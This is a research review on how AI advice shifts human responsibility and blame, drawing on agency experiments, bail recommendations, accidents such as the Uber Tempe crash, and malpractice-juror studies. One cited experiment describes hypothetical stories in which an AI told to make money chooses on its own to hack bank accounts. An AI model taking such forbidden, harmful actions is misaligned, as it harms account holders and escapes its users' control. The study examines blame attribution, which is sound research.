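| Bobby can act | 63 | 62 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

In both experiments, which had 123 and 102 participants in their final analyses, people felt less in control when Bobby could step in. Le and colleagues analysed only trials on which the participant had acted, so people felt less in control even of circles they had stopped themselves. When Bobby could only watch, participants' ratings were about the same as when they worked alone.

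The timing measure moved in the opposite direction. Delays seemed shorter to participants when Bobby could act, which would suggest a stronger sense of agency. Le and colleagues propose that stopping the circle felt more like a choice when participants could have left it to Bobby. But the statistical evidence for this change was weak, and in the second experiment there was no reliable difference between a Bobby that could act and one that only watched.

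Researchers also disagree about what the timing illusion measures, since some have found it with involuntary movements. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an earlier experiment by Obhi and Hall in which the illusion disappeared when people worked with a computer, even if they knew they had caused the tone themselves. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that the measure tracks the sense of agency in pairs of people but not when a person works with a computer. The fall in control ratings is therefore the more convincing result.

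Participants also acted less often with Bobby. In the first experiment, they stopped the circle on 82 per cent of trials when alone and on 68 per cent when Bobby could help. Bobby sometimes acted first and waiting saved points, so the drop need not mean that participants were careless. How often they acted did not predict how much control they felt.

The effect may have little to do with AI in particular. Dolan (2026) points out in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* that nobody in these experiments worked with a human partner. In the experiments for a thesis, *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, participants felt less in control with a partner, whether the researchers described it as a human, a robot or a preprogrammed computer. But Ciardo and colleagues, whose work Le and colleagues set out to extend, found this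 drop with a robot and not with a mechanical pump.

The software that reads head scans cannot sign a report. In that respect it resembles the version of Bobby that only watched, which did not significantly change how much control people felt. But the software also gives the radiologist an answer, which Bobby never did, so neither version of Bobby closely matches advisory AI.

### Sharing a choice with a person or a computer

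In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) compared human and computer partners. Their 399 participants, mostly students in Jena, played a game about dividing money. A player could choose an equal split of 5 units each or a selfish split that gave each decision-maker 6 units and the recipient 1.

Some players decided alone. Others decided in pairs, and the selfish split went ahead only if both chose it. In a third group, a computer made the second choice on behalf of another player, who still received the money. Participants knew that the computer chose each option as often as people had in earlier rounds.

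On a scale from 0 to 100, players felt 14 points less responsible for the outcome when they shared the decision with another person than when they decided alone. Players with a computer partner felt about 2 points less responsible than those with a human partner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Adding the two differences gives a drop of about 16 points between deciding alone and deciding with a computer. Feelings of guilt did not differ significantly between the groups.

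Either member of a pair could have prevented the selfish split. If people are responsible for outcomes they could have prevented, sharing the decision did not reduce either player's responsibility, yet players felt less responsible. If radiologists react similarly when two of them must clear a scan before a patient goes home, adding a second reader could make both feel less responsible, even though either can still keep the patient in hospital.

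It is less clear whether sharing the decision changed what people did. Selfish choices were least common among people who decided alone, more common with a computer partner and most common with a human partner, but Kirchkamp and Strobel found none of these differences significant. Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) reported "a strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility" in a conference abstract, but they reported no such effect in the abstracts of the 2018 paper and the 2019 journal version. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the effect of a computer partner depends on which question players are asked. In the 2018 data, players felt about equally responsible for the overall outcome with either kind of partner, but about 19 points more responsible for the other decision-maker's payout when a computer chose on that person's behalf, a statistically significant difference.

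The computer in this game only imitated human choices, so players had no reason to think it knew better than they did. People may react differently to software they believe is more accurate than they are. The effect can also go the other way. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people took more responsibility for a bad outcome when they imagined working with an AI instead of a colleague.

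### Recommendations as cover

People may also follow a recommendation because it gives them someone else to blame. The best field evidence comes from judges in Kentucky, who decide whether an arrested person must pay money bail to leave jail before trial. In 2011, a court official would phone the judge with details of the case, often including a risk rating of low, moderate or high based on a twelve-question checklist, and the judge would decide within a few minutes.

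In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate risk. The checklist and the ratings stayed the same, and judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk". *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares decisions before and after the change, using about 131,000 cases. High-risk defendants serve as the control group because the law made no recommendation for them.

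The recommendation seems to have done more than give judges information, since they could already hear the risk rating. After it was introduced, releases without money bail rose by about 50 per cent among low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law also required judges to consider the rating, which Albright estimates they had previously used in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for that, Albright concludes that the recommendation itself increased such releases by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

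Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a mistake less costly for the judge. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

P(misconduct if released) × cost of being blamed > P(detention if bail is set) × cost of detaining someone

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of misconduct, meaning a new arrest or a missed court date, and a 50 per cent chance of staying in jail if the judge sets bail. The judge rates how bad each outcome would be for the judge personally, giving 10 to blame for misconduct and 3 to detention. Multiplying each rating by its probability gives 2 for release and 1.5 for bail, so the judge sets bail. If the AI's recommendation lowers the rating for blame to 6, the figure for release falls to 1.2 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed.

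As Albright told McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*, some of the blame for a lenient choice may now go to the legislature. As anecdotal support, Albright cites a report that judges in New York routinely said they had released people only because the law forced them to. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how judges use risk scores to manage their legitimacy.

But Albright did not measure how responsible the judges felt. They may have changed their decisions out of respect for the legislature, or because following the recommendation was slightly easier than giving a reason to override it. Any protection from blame that the recommendation offered was also far from complete. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the median Kentucky judge released only 37 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail.

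The Kentucky data show that a recommendation can lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. They do not show that the judges checked cases less carefully, and some of the additional releases may have been better decisions. The judges' protection from blame also came from a law. A radiologist has only the software's all-clear, which gives protection only if patients, colleagues and courts accept it as an excuse.

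### From feeling less responsible to missing errors

None of these studies shows that feeling less responsible causes people to miss errors. To test that, researchers would have to vary reviewers' sense of responsibility while keeping the cases, the advice and the available options the same, and then count the errors the reviewers miss.

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) measured how responsible people felt and how many errors they missed, to test for "social loafing", the tendency to put less effort into a task when working in a team. In the experiment, 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the others checked boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The marks were all correct in the first three-quarters of the task, but five defects were left unmarked in the last quarter.

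Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five defects, against 4.2 for those working alone. Yet the two groups spent about the same time on each board, uncovered about as much of each image, and did not differ significantly in how responsible they said they felt. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students in the robot group looked at the defects without fully taking them in.

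This weakens the case that people miss errors because they feel less responsible. A run of correct marks could have made the students less attentive without changing how responsible they felt, as in the usual explanation of automation bias. But the study was small, and the researchers measured responsibility with a single question about the whole task. The difference in defects found also fell just short of the usual significance threshold for a two-sided test.

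Loafing may be less of a problem for radiologists who sign their own reports. Research on human teams finds more loafing when nobody can identify each person's contribution, and a signature makes the radiologist's contribution easy to identify. But people also loaf more when a partner performs well, so good software may encourage it.

A survey of drivers also fails to support the last step. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports that drivers' sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control of a self-driving car in an emergency. Drivers who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of the situation. The survey recorded stated intentions, which may not predict what drivers would do on the road.

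Other researchers have tried to make people feel more accountable, with mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an automated aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers had made accountable.

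*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on professional pilots did not significantly affect their performance. In a later analysis, pilots who already felt accountable did differ from the others. But that comparison cannot show that feeling accountable caused the difference, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check their instruments more often.

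Accountability might also reduce errors without changing how responsible anyone feels. A radiologist who expects a colleague to re-read a sample of their "clear" reports has a reason to look harder, even if they still think of the decision as partly the software's.

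## Whom observers blame

Elish argues that when an accident makes the news, observers tend to blame the person closest to the machine, even if that person had little control over it. Her term "moral crumple zone" comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

### Operators who took the blame

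In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water and partly melted. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe had accidentally cut off the flow of water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The backup supply couldn't replace it, because someone had left other valves closed after a routine test two days earlier. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and switched off the remaining emergency pumps.

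Switching off the pumps made the accident much worse, and within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish agrees that the operators made mistakes but looks at why they made them. No gauge in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks but kept the reactor running, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

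Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. A pilot raised the nose when the right response was to lower it, and the aircraft stalled. The stall warning then became misleading. It stopped when the nose was extremely high, because the computer treated the readings as invalid, and started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose and the readings became valid.

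Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. Even so, American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish thinks the rules of aviation encourage this. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When a bad handover causes an accident, no certified part has failed, so only the pilot can be found at fault.

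Operators sometimes escape blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine overdosed patients, newspapers blamed the computer, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the overdoses, because the screen indicated that the machine had not delivered a dose. The software had also plainly malfunctioned, whereas the automatic systems in the reactor and the airliner had largely worked as designed. The technicians may also have escaped blame because the story broke almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault.

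A radiologist who signs off on a scan that the software wrongly marked clear is in a worse position than those technicians. The software may have performed within its known error rate, so nobody can point to a malfunction. The missed bleed may also be easy to see on the images once someone knows where it is.

Elish picked these accidents to illustrate an idea, so we can't use them to estimate how often operators take the blame unfairly. She wrote about press coverage and public perceptions, mostly in the United States, and did not cover legal liability.

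### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong.

According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), the car's system detected the pedestrian, Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to determine what she was or that she was heading into the car's path. Uber had deactivated the automatic emergency braking and relied on the safety driver to step in.

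Vasquez was looking down. The authorities said she was streaming a television show on a phone. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on her own phone, on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone.

Elish recounts that in the days after the crash, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges. Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges against Uber but charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020, Shepardson reported for Reuters. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

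The National Transportation Safety Board had concluded that Vasquez's failure to watch the road was the main cause, but it also cited Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. At the hearing, the defence argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put Vasquez in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez "had one job and one job only".

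After the crash, Arizona's governor banned Uber from further testing its self-driving cars in the state, and Uber pulled them out. But the only person convicted of a crime was the safety driver.

### When the nearest person deserves it

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe Vasquez as a moral crumple zone and expect AI to create more of them. In one of their examples, a hospital assigns a nurse to check a medical chatbot. If the chatbot recommends a drug that is dangerous for the patient and the nurse doesn't notice, people blame the nurse. Kroll and colleagues compare this to the early days of factory machinery, when owners and machine designers blamed injuries on misuse by workers.

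They use the term whether or not the operator could have helped prevent the accident. The operator may therefore be blamed unfairly, or may deserve blame along with other people who escape it.

The blame placed on the Three Mile Island operators is closer to undeserved. They controlled the pumps, but their instruments misled them about the water level, so they lacked the knowledge that moral responsibility usually requires. Vasquez is harder to excuse because she knew that watching the road was her job, and she would have had a good chance of seeing Herzberg if she had been doing it.

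The case against Uber is just as strong. Bainbridge had explained decades earlier why people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, so Uber could expect its drivers' attention to lapse. It still left a single driver as the last safeguard. Neither party's failings excuse the other's, since responsibility is not a fixed quantity to divide up. The Tempe case seems unfair mainly because prosecutors charged only the driver.

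One way to judge such cases is to ask whether other competent reviewers would have made the same mistake. If most would have, the design of the job is probably at fault. After a missed bleed, a hospital could test this by slipping the scan into several radiologists' ordinary queues, with the same "clear" verdict from the AI and the same two minutes to read it, and counting how many miss it. Asking them whether they can see the bleed would make it much easier to spot, because they would know there was something to find.

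Comparing the radiologist with colleagues has a weakness. If everyone in the department habitually glances at "clear" scans for ten seconds, most of them will miss the bleed too. The comparison would then show that the radiologist was no worse than the others, but they may all be careless.

### An AI instead of a colleague

The accidents don't show how much blame the operators would have received if they had worked with another person instead of a machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, by Greg Nyilasy and colleagues, reports four experiments on this question with 1,801 participants. The participants judged an invented case after the fact, unlike those in the studies of how responsible people feel during a task.

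Participants read about a two-member team that assessed loan applications at a bank. One member was human, and the other was either a second human or an AI system. The bank later discovered an error, such as discriminatory lending, and an audit found the team responsible, but participants weren't told which member had caused the error. They divided the responsibility by placing a slider between the two members. In the table, 100 means the human they were judging was fully responsible, and 0 means the teammate was.

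| Whom participants judged | The team's error | Human's share with an AI teammate | Human's share with a human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| An employee | Falsified client information | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| An employee | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| Themselves | Loans that clients could not repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
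| An employee | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

(For the falsified information, the paper also gives 65.6 in one place, which would make the difference about 14 points. The lower figure fits better with the average effect of 12.15 points that it reports for that experiment.)

In every comparison, the human received a larger share of the blame when the teammate was an AI. This was true even when participants judged themselves, although people usually prefer to blame someone else. The seriousness of the error made no significant difference. Wrong file numbers, which only caused extra work for another team, produced about the same effect as falsified information that led clients into debt they could not afford.

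The AI still received a lot of the responsibility, between 35 and 52 points out of 100. In the experiment with the falsified information, most participants put the slider near the middle when both team members were human, but answers were about twice as spread out when one was an AI. Some participants may have seen the AI as just a tool and others as a full member of the team.

Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the human more responsible because they believe the AI has less autonomy. They tested this by asking who had more freedom to plan the work and who could decide more without consulting anyone. The human's share of autonomy was 17.6 points higher with an AI teammate, and each extra point of autonomy went with 0.30 extra points of responsibility. Multiplying the two gives 5.3 points, a little under half of the 12.15-point effect, which leaves 6.8 points unexplained.

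Participants also thought the AI had less of a mind than a human teammate, for example that it was less able to tell right from wrong. But this did not predict how much responsibility they gave the human. On this account, people's judgments of responsibility depend more on how free the AI is to choose than on how clever it seems.

The evidence for autonomy is only a correlation, though. Participants rated autonomy right after responsibility, on a similar slider, so they may have matched the second rating to the first. A stronger test would vary how much autonomy the AI has in the story.

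Another problem is that the slider automatically gives the human every point that participants withhold from the AI. The results therefore don't show whether participants thought the human deserved more blame or thought an AI can't deserve as much blame as a person. Participants had no way to blame the bank or the company that built the AI. In the experiment with the falsified information, they used one of the three sliders to indicate who should take most of the punishment, and it is hard to see how anyone would punish an AI. In the first experiment, participants rated only responsibility, on a single slider, and the effect was the smallest.

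All four experiments used imagined cases from the same kind of bank team, and the researchers did not publicly commit to their analysis in advance. The AI was a teammate rather than an adviser, and nobody in the story had the job of checking its work or had the last word. A reviewer has more freedom than such a teammate, so if autonomy explains the results, the reviewer's share of the blame might be larger still, but the experiments didn't test this.

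### An AI instead of a simple tool

Other research seems to point the opposite way. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that an AI assistant took some of the responsibility away from a human driver. In their preregistered main experiment, 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. The stories varied in whether the system was active, whether it gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and whether the drive ended in a crash or a near miss.

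Participants rated how much they agreed that the driver and the AI were each responsible, using 200-point scales. When there was a crash, the driver's rating was 28 points lower if the AI had been active than if it had been inactive, and the AI's rating was 47 points higher. The driver's rating was still 68 points higher than the active AI's. It made no difference whether the system spoke or vibrated, so a human-like voice can't explain the result.

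The AI received much more credit than blame. Its rating was 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash, about the same as the driver's. People may be more willing to credit an assistant for helping to avoid a crash than to blame it for one.

A follow-up with 194 people replaced the AI with a non-AI tool, again in stories that ended in a crash. This time the researchers found no significant change for either the driver or the tool. They conclude that even a very basic AI shares responsibility with its user, while an ordinary tool does not. Yet participants also described the AI as a tool.

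The evidence that AI differs from an ordinary tool is stronger for the AI's own rating than for the driver's. Switching on the AI raised its rating by 47 points, whereas switching on the ordinary tool lowered the tool's rating by 14. The driver's rating fell by 28 points with the AI and by 17 with the ordinary tool. The 17-point fall was not significant in the main statistical model, but the gap between the two falls is too small to show convincingly that observers excuse drivers who use AI but not those who use other equipment.

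These stories also differ from the case of a missed bleed because they varied in whether the system was active and whether the car crashed, but not in whether the system's advice was right.

### An AI instead of a human adviser

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, studied choices involving real money instead of imagined cases. One group chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some of them first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by either another participant or GPT-4.

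A separate sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. For each choice, they had 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them to punish the decision-maker. Each point they spent took three points from the decision-maker. The researchers converted the points into money for a random tenth of the judges and the people they had judged.

| What the decision-maker had read before choosing selfishly | Points spent on punishment, AI advice | Points spent on punishment, human advice |
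|---|---|---|
| Advice to be selfish | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Advice to be generous | 6.03 | 6.21 |

Judges spent an average of 5.41 points punishing people who had been selfish without any advice. Bad advice therefore partly excused selfishness, reducing the punishment by about a fifth, while ignoring good advice made it harsher. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no detectable difference.

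The judges did hold a human adviser slightly more responsible than an AI when the decision-maker had followed a recommendation to choose selfishly. On a scale from 0 (the decision-maker is fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser is fully responsible), they gave the human 37.8 and the AI 35.7. Leib and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. They also gave the judges no way to punish the adviser, so a judge who thought a human adviser deserved more punishment than an AI could not act on that view.

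The two-point gap is much smaller than the gaps in the bank experiments, perhaps because it was clear who had made the decision. Even a human adviser received well under half of the responsibility, which left less room for an AI's share to be lower. A signed radiology report also makes it clear who decided, so if that clarity explains the small gap, replacing a human adviser with software might change the radiologist's share of the blame very little.

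However, the selfish people in this experiment knew that the charity would get nothing, whereas a radiologist who accepts a wrong "clear" usually doesn't know that it is wrong. Not knowing seems a better excuse, but checking the advice was part of the radiologist's job, which weakens that excuse.

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) compared how people judge AI systems and humans in stories based on real bail cases from Florida. The AI or human advised on bail in one experiment and made the decision in the other, with 200 participants in each. Participants blamed AI systems and humans to a similar degree and wanted both to justify what they had done. But they were more inclined to give humans continuing duties, such as making sure that somebody protected the defendant's rights.

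That study predates the spread of chatbots, and public attitudes may have changed since. It still shows that people can hold one party responsible for preventing a harm and blame another once it has happened.

### An AI that corrects the expert

Software can also catch a mistake that the human made. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects people who depend on an expert's advice. Its 157 participants played students planning their courses with an academic adviser. In half of the versions of the scenario, the student picked an invalid course and the adviser missed it at first. Depending on the version, the adviser then found the error using a rule book, asked an AI to check the schedule, or received an automatic alert from the AI. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

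Participants trusted the adviser less after an error and were less willing to use that adviser again, even though the final schedule was right. They trusted the AI about as much when it had corrected an error as when there had been no error to correct.

The AI's involvement also did not significantly reduce the loss of trust in the adviser. The average loss was largest without AI and smallest with automatic alerts, and a study of 157 people in six groups could easily miss a modest effect. Kim and colleagues infer that people still held the adviser responsible, though they asked participants about trust, not responsibility. The AI in the study was never wrong, so the results don't show how much trust people would lose in an AI that made an error itself.

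If patients react in the same way, radiologists could lose their trust even when the software works well, for example when patients hear that it found a bleed the radiologist had overlooked. Those patients may also give the software no credit for finding it.

### Who chose the harmful step

In most of the studies so far, the AI shared a decision, gave advice or corrected someone. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) varied how much the AI decided for itself. In its stories, someone loses money because an AI system hacked bank accounts. Participants rated how much they blamed the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so a higher rating for one did not require a lower rating for the other.

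When the user ordered the AI to hack the accounts, participants gave the user 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When the user only asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to do it by hacking, the AI received 74 and the user 50. So people sometimes blame an AI more than its user. Participants' ratings of who caused the harm followed the same pattern.

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. This allows a direct comparison between a human and an AI in the same role:

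| Role in the story | Blame if a human did it | Blame if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the accounts as ordered | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the accounts | 94 | 74 |

In every role, observers gave the AI 20 to 40 points less blame than a human. Blame also depended on the role, since an AI that chose to hack received far more than a human who had only asked for money.

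An AI that gives an order is the closest of these to an adviser. It received 57 points, and the human who obeyed it received 87. The comparison with a radiologist who misses an AI's error is loose, because anyone who hacks a bank account knows that it is wrong.

In another experiment, the story included the company that developed the AI. The company had either skipped its security tests or ignored their results. Participants saw the company as a major cause of the harm. They blamed the user less than when the story did not mention a developer, especially if the user had only asked for money. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

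This casts some doubt on the size of the effect in the bank experiments, where participants could choose only between the employee and the AI. Some of the blame that went to the employee might have gone to a developer or the bank if either had been an option. The clinicians whom LaRocco and colleagues surveyed had that option and rated organisations as more responsible than individuals. But the developer in the hacking story had behaved badly, and one that had tested its product properly would probably attract less blame.

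### Between a tool and a person

In much of this evidence, observers blame an AI more than they would an ordinary tool but less than they would a person in the same role.

| Study | What the researchers compared the AI with | The AI's role | What participants rated | How the AI fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longin and colleagues | A tool without AI | Warns a driver | Responsibility, on separate scales | More responsible than the tool |
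| Nyilasy and colleagues | A human teammate | Shares a decision | Responsibility, as a split | About 7 to 13 points less |
| Leib and colleagues | A human adviser | Gives advice | Responsibility, as a split, and punishment of the decision-maker | About 2 points less; same punishment |
| Carro and Lagnado | A human in the same role | Gives orders or acts | Blame, on separate scales | 20 to 40 points less |
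| Lima and colleagues | A human adviser or decision-maker | Advises or decides | Eight kinds of responsibility | Similar blame; fewer duties |

The pattern would explain how an AI can seem both to reduce a person's responsibility and to add to it. Observers see a driver with an AI assistant as less responsible than a driver with no help, but they see a bank employee with an AI teammate as more responsible than one with a human teammate. These results are compatible because they compare the AI with different alternatives.

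Only one pair of experiments, about driving, supports the claim that people blame an AI more than they blame a tool. There is more evidence that they blame an AI less than they blame a person, but the bail study found similar levels of blame for both. Carro and Lagnado also cite earlier research in which people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, and robots more than humans for refusing to harm one person to save several.

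Leib and colleagues' experiment was the only one of the five to compare people with no adviser, an AI adviser and a human adviser. If the pattern held, punishment would have been harshest without advice, milder after bad advice from an AI and mildest after bad advice from a person. It was harshest without advice, but bad advice reduced it equally whether it came from an AI or a person. Observers may see a small difference in responsibility but not think it worth paying to punish one person more than the other.

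None of the five studies asked about a professional who had failed to catch an AI's mistake, the situation researchers put to mock jurors. The pattern suggests that blame for a missed bleed depends heavily on what people compare it with. A radiologist who relied on the software has a partial excuse compared with one who read the scan alone, but may look more to blame than if a second radiologist had also missed the bleed, because the other reader was only software. An inquiry that also looks at the developer's tests and the hospital's rota might change that judgement more than either comparison.

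## How jurors and courts judge professionals who relied on AI

Malpractice claims usually settle out of court, and few negligence cases about medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked mock jurors to judge hypothetical cases. Rulings against lawyers are easier to find, because courts have repeatedly penalised those who filed AI-generated text without checking it.

### What the patient has to prove

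Suppose the patient in the head-scan case sues the radiologist for negligence. To win, the patient has to prove duty, breach, causation and harm.

Duty is rarely disputed, because a radiologist who reads a patient's scan owes that patient reasonable care. Harm is clear in this case because the patient has lasting damage. If the bleed had healed by itself, the patient would have no claim, however careless the reading.

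Causation can be harder to prove. The patient must show that finding the bleed would probably have prevented the damage. If prompt treatment would have saved only 40 of every 100 such patients, an English court would normally reject the claim, because this patient would more likely than not have suffered the damage anyway. Courts in some US states would award part of the compensation for the lost chance.

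The software matters most in deciding breach. A careful radiologist can miss a thin bleed, so missing one is not automatically negligent. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports that US courts traditionally judged physicians by the custom of their profession, but some now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. Under either standard, the software's result can become evidence. A wrong "clear" might make the radiologist's mistake look more understandable, while a correct flag shows that the bleed was detectable.

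In the United States, a lay jury usually decides whether a professional breached the duty of care, after hearing experts hired by each side. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that German judges rely heavily on an independent, court-appointed expert.

### Why the claim lands on the clinician

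Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, compare the clinician to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. The idea resembles Elish's moral crumple zone but is specific to legal liability.

Under NHS England guidance, a healthcare professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. But the professional may know little about how the AI reached its recommendation. For example, a doctor using a tool that recommends diabetes treatment may not know that the tool is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds.

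An injured patient's lawyer has to choose whom to sue. To sue the developer, the lawyer needs expensive experts to find and prove a defect in an opaque system. In England, it is also doubtful whether software sold without hardware counts as a product under product liability law. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and the clinician's decision is more directly linked to the injury. The clinician's employer can also afford to pay.

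Even when an employer pays the damages under vicarious liability, a court must first find that the clinician was negligent. A patient can instead sue the hospital for its own failings, such as poor training, but Lawton and colleagues think that claim is harder to prove. A clinician who loses can seek a contribution from the developer, but must show that the developer is also liable for the injury, the same difficulty that deterred the patient from suing the developer. The developer's contract may also rule out a contribution.

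This explains why clinicians are the easiest people to sue, but not how often they will lose. The patient still has to prove a breach, and a radiologist who read the scan carefully has a defence. Lawton and colleagues also reason from the general rules of English law, not from decided cases about medical AI. For a hospital employee, the finding of fault and the distress that follows may be a greater burden than the money. Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians involved in such incidents can develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress.

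One proposal is to change what the AI provides. For example, a diabetes tool could predict the results of each treatment without recommending one, leaving the clinician and patient to decide together. The clinician would still be liable for a careless decision, but would understand the decision better and have more control over it.

### Accepting or rejecting a recommended dose

Some legal scholars expected malpractice law to discourage physicians from following unusual AI advice, because courts favour standard care. In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues tested this on a nationally representative sample of US adults. Participants read about a hospital AI that recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The dose is either the standard 900 milligrams every three weeks or a non-standard 4,500. The physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient.

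Each participant read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians from German university hospitals. These 2,808 people were a little over half of those who took part, as the rest did not finish or failed an attention check. The researchers told participants that the physician's decision had caused the harm, so the only open question was whether the decision had been reasonable.

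In both experiments, the AI's advice was wrong for the patient whenever the physician accepted it, and Tobia and colleagues count the advice as correct whenever the physician rejected it.

| AI's advice | Physician's decision | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose (wrong) | Accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
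| Standard dose (correct) | Rejected | Non-standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose (wrong) | Accepted | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose (correct) | Rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint on a seven-point scale.)

Laypeople in both countries thought it most reasonable to accept advice to give the standard dose, even though the advice was wrong. Every group gave its lowest rating to the physician who rejected such advice. That physician had both overridden the AI and given an unusual dose, so people had two reasons to object.

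When the AI recommended the unusual dose, rejecting it gave the physician no clear protection. The 2023 US ratings were 5.16 for accepting the dose and 5.03 for rejecting it, which Tacconelli and colleagues call statistically equivalent. But their test only rules out a difference of more than about 0.8 points, a threshold larger than the 0.71-point gap they found for standard advice. The confidence interval is more informative, running from 0.10 points in favour of rejecting the advice to 0.36 in favour of accepting it.

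The direction of the US results stayed the same over three years, but the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. The wording of the question also changed slightly, so it is hard to tell whether Americans had become less impressed by medical AI.

German physicians were more lenient than laypeople and rated accepting the AI's advice about equally whether or not the dose was standard. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that all three groups consider both the AI's advice and standard care. But for the physicians, the test for that combined pattern was not statistically significant, and a simple preference for following the AI would fit their ratings about as well. These physicians may also have had less experience judging colleagues than the experts German courts appoint.

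All but one of the averages in the table are above 4, the middle of the scale. Most of these physicians therefore looked fairly reasonable, and a difference of half a point may not change a verdict. Neither experiment included a physician who worked without AI, so the results don't show whether having the software helps or harms a defendant overall.

### When the software also missed the bleed

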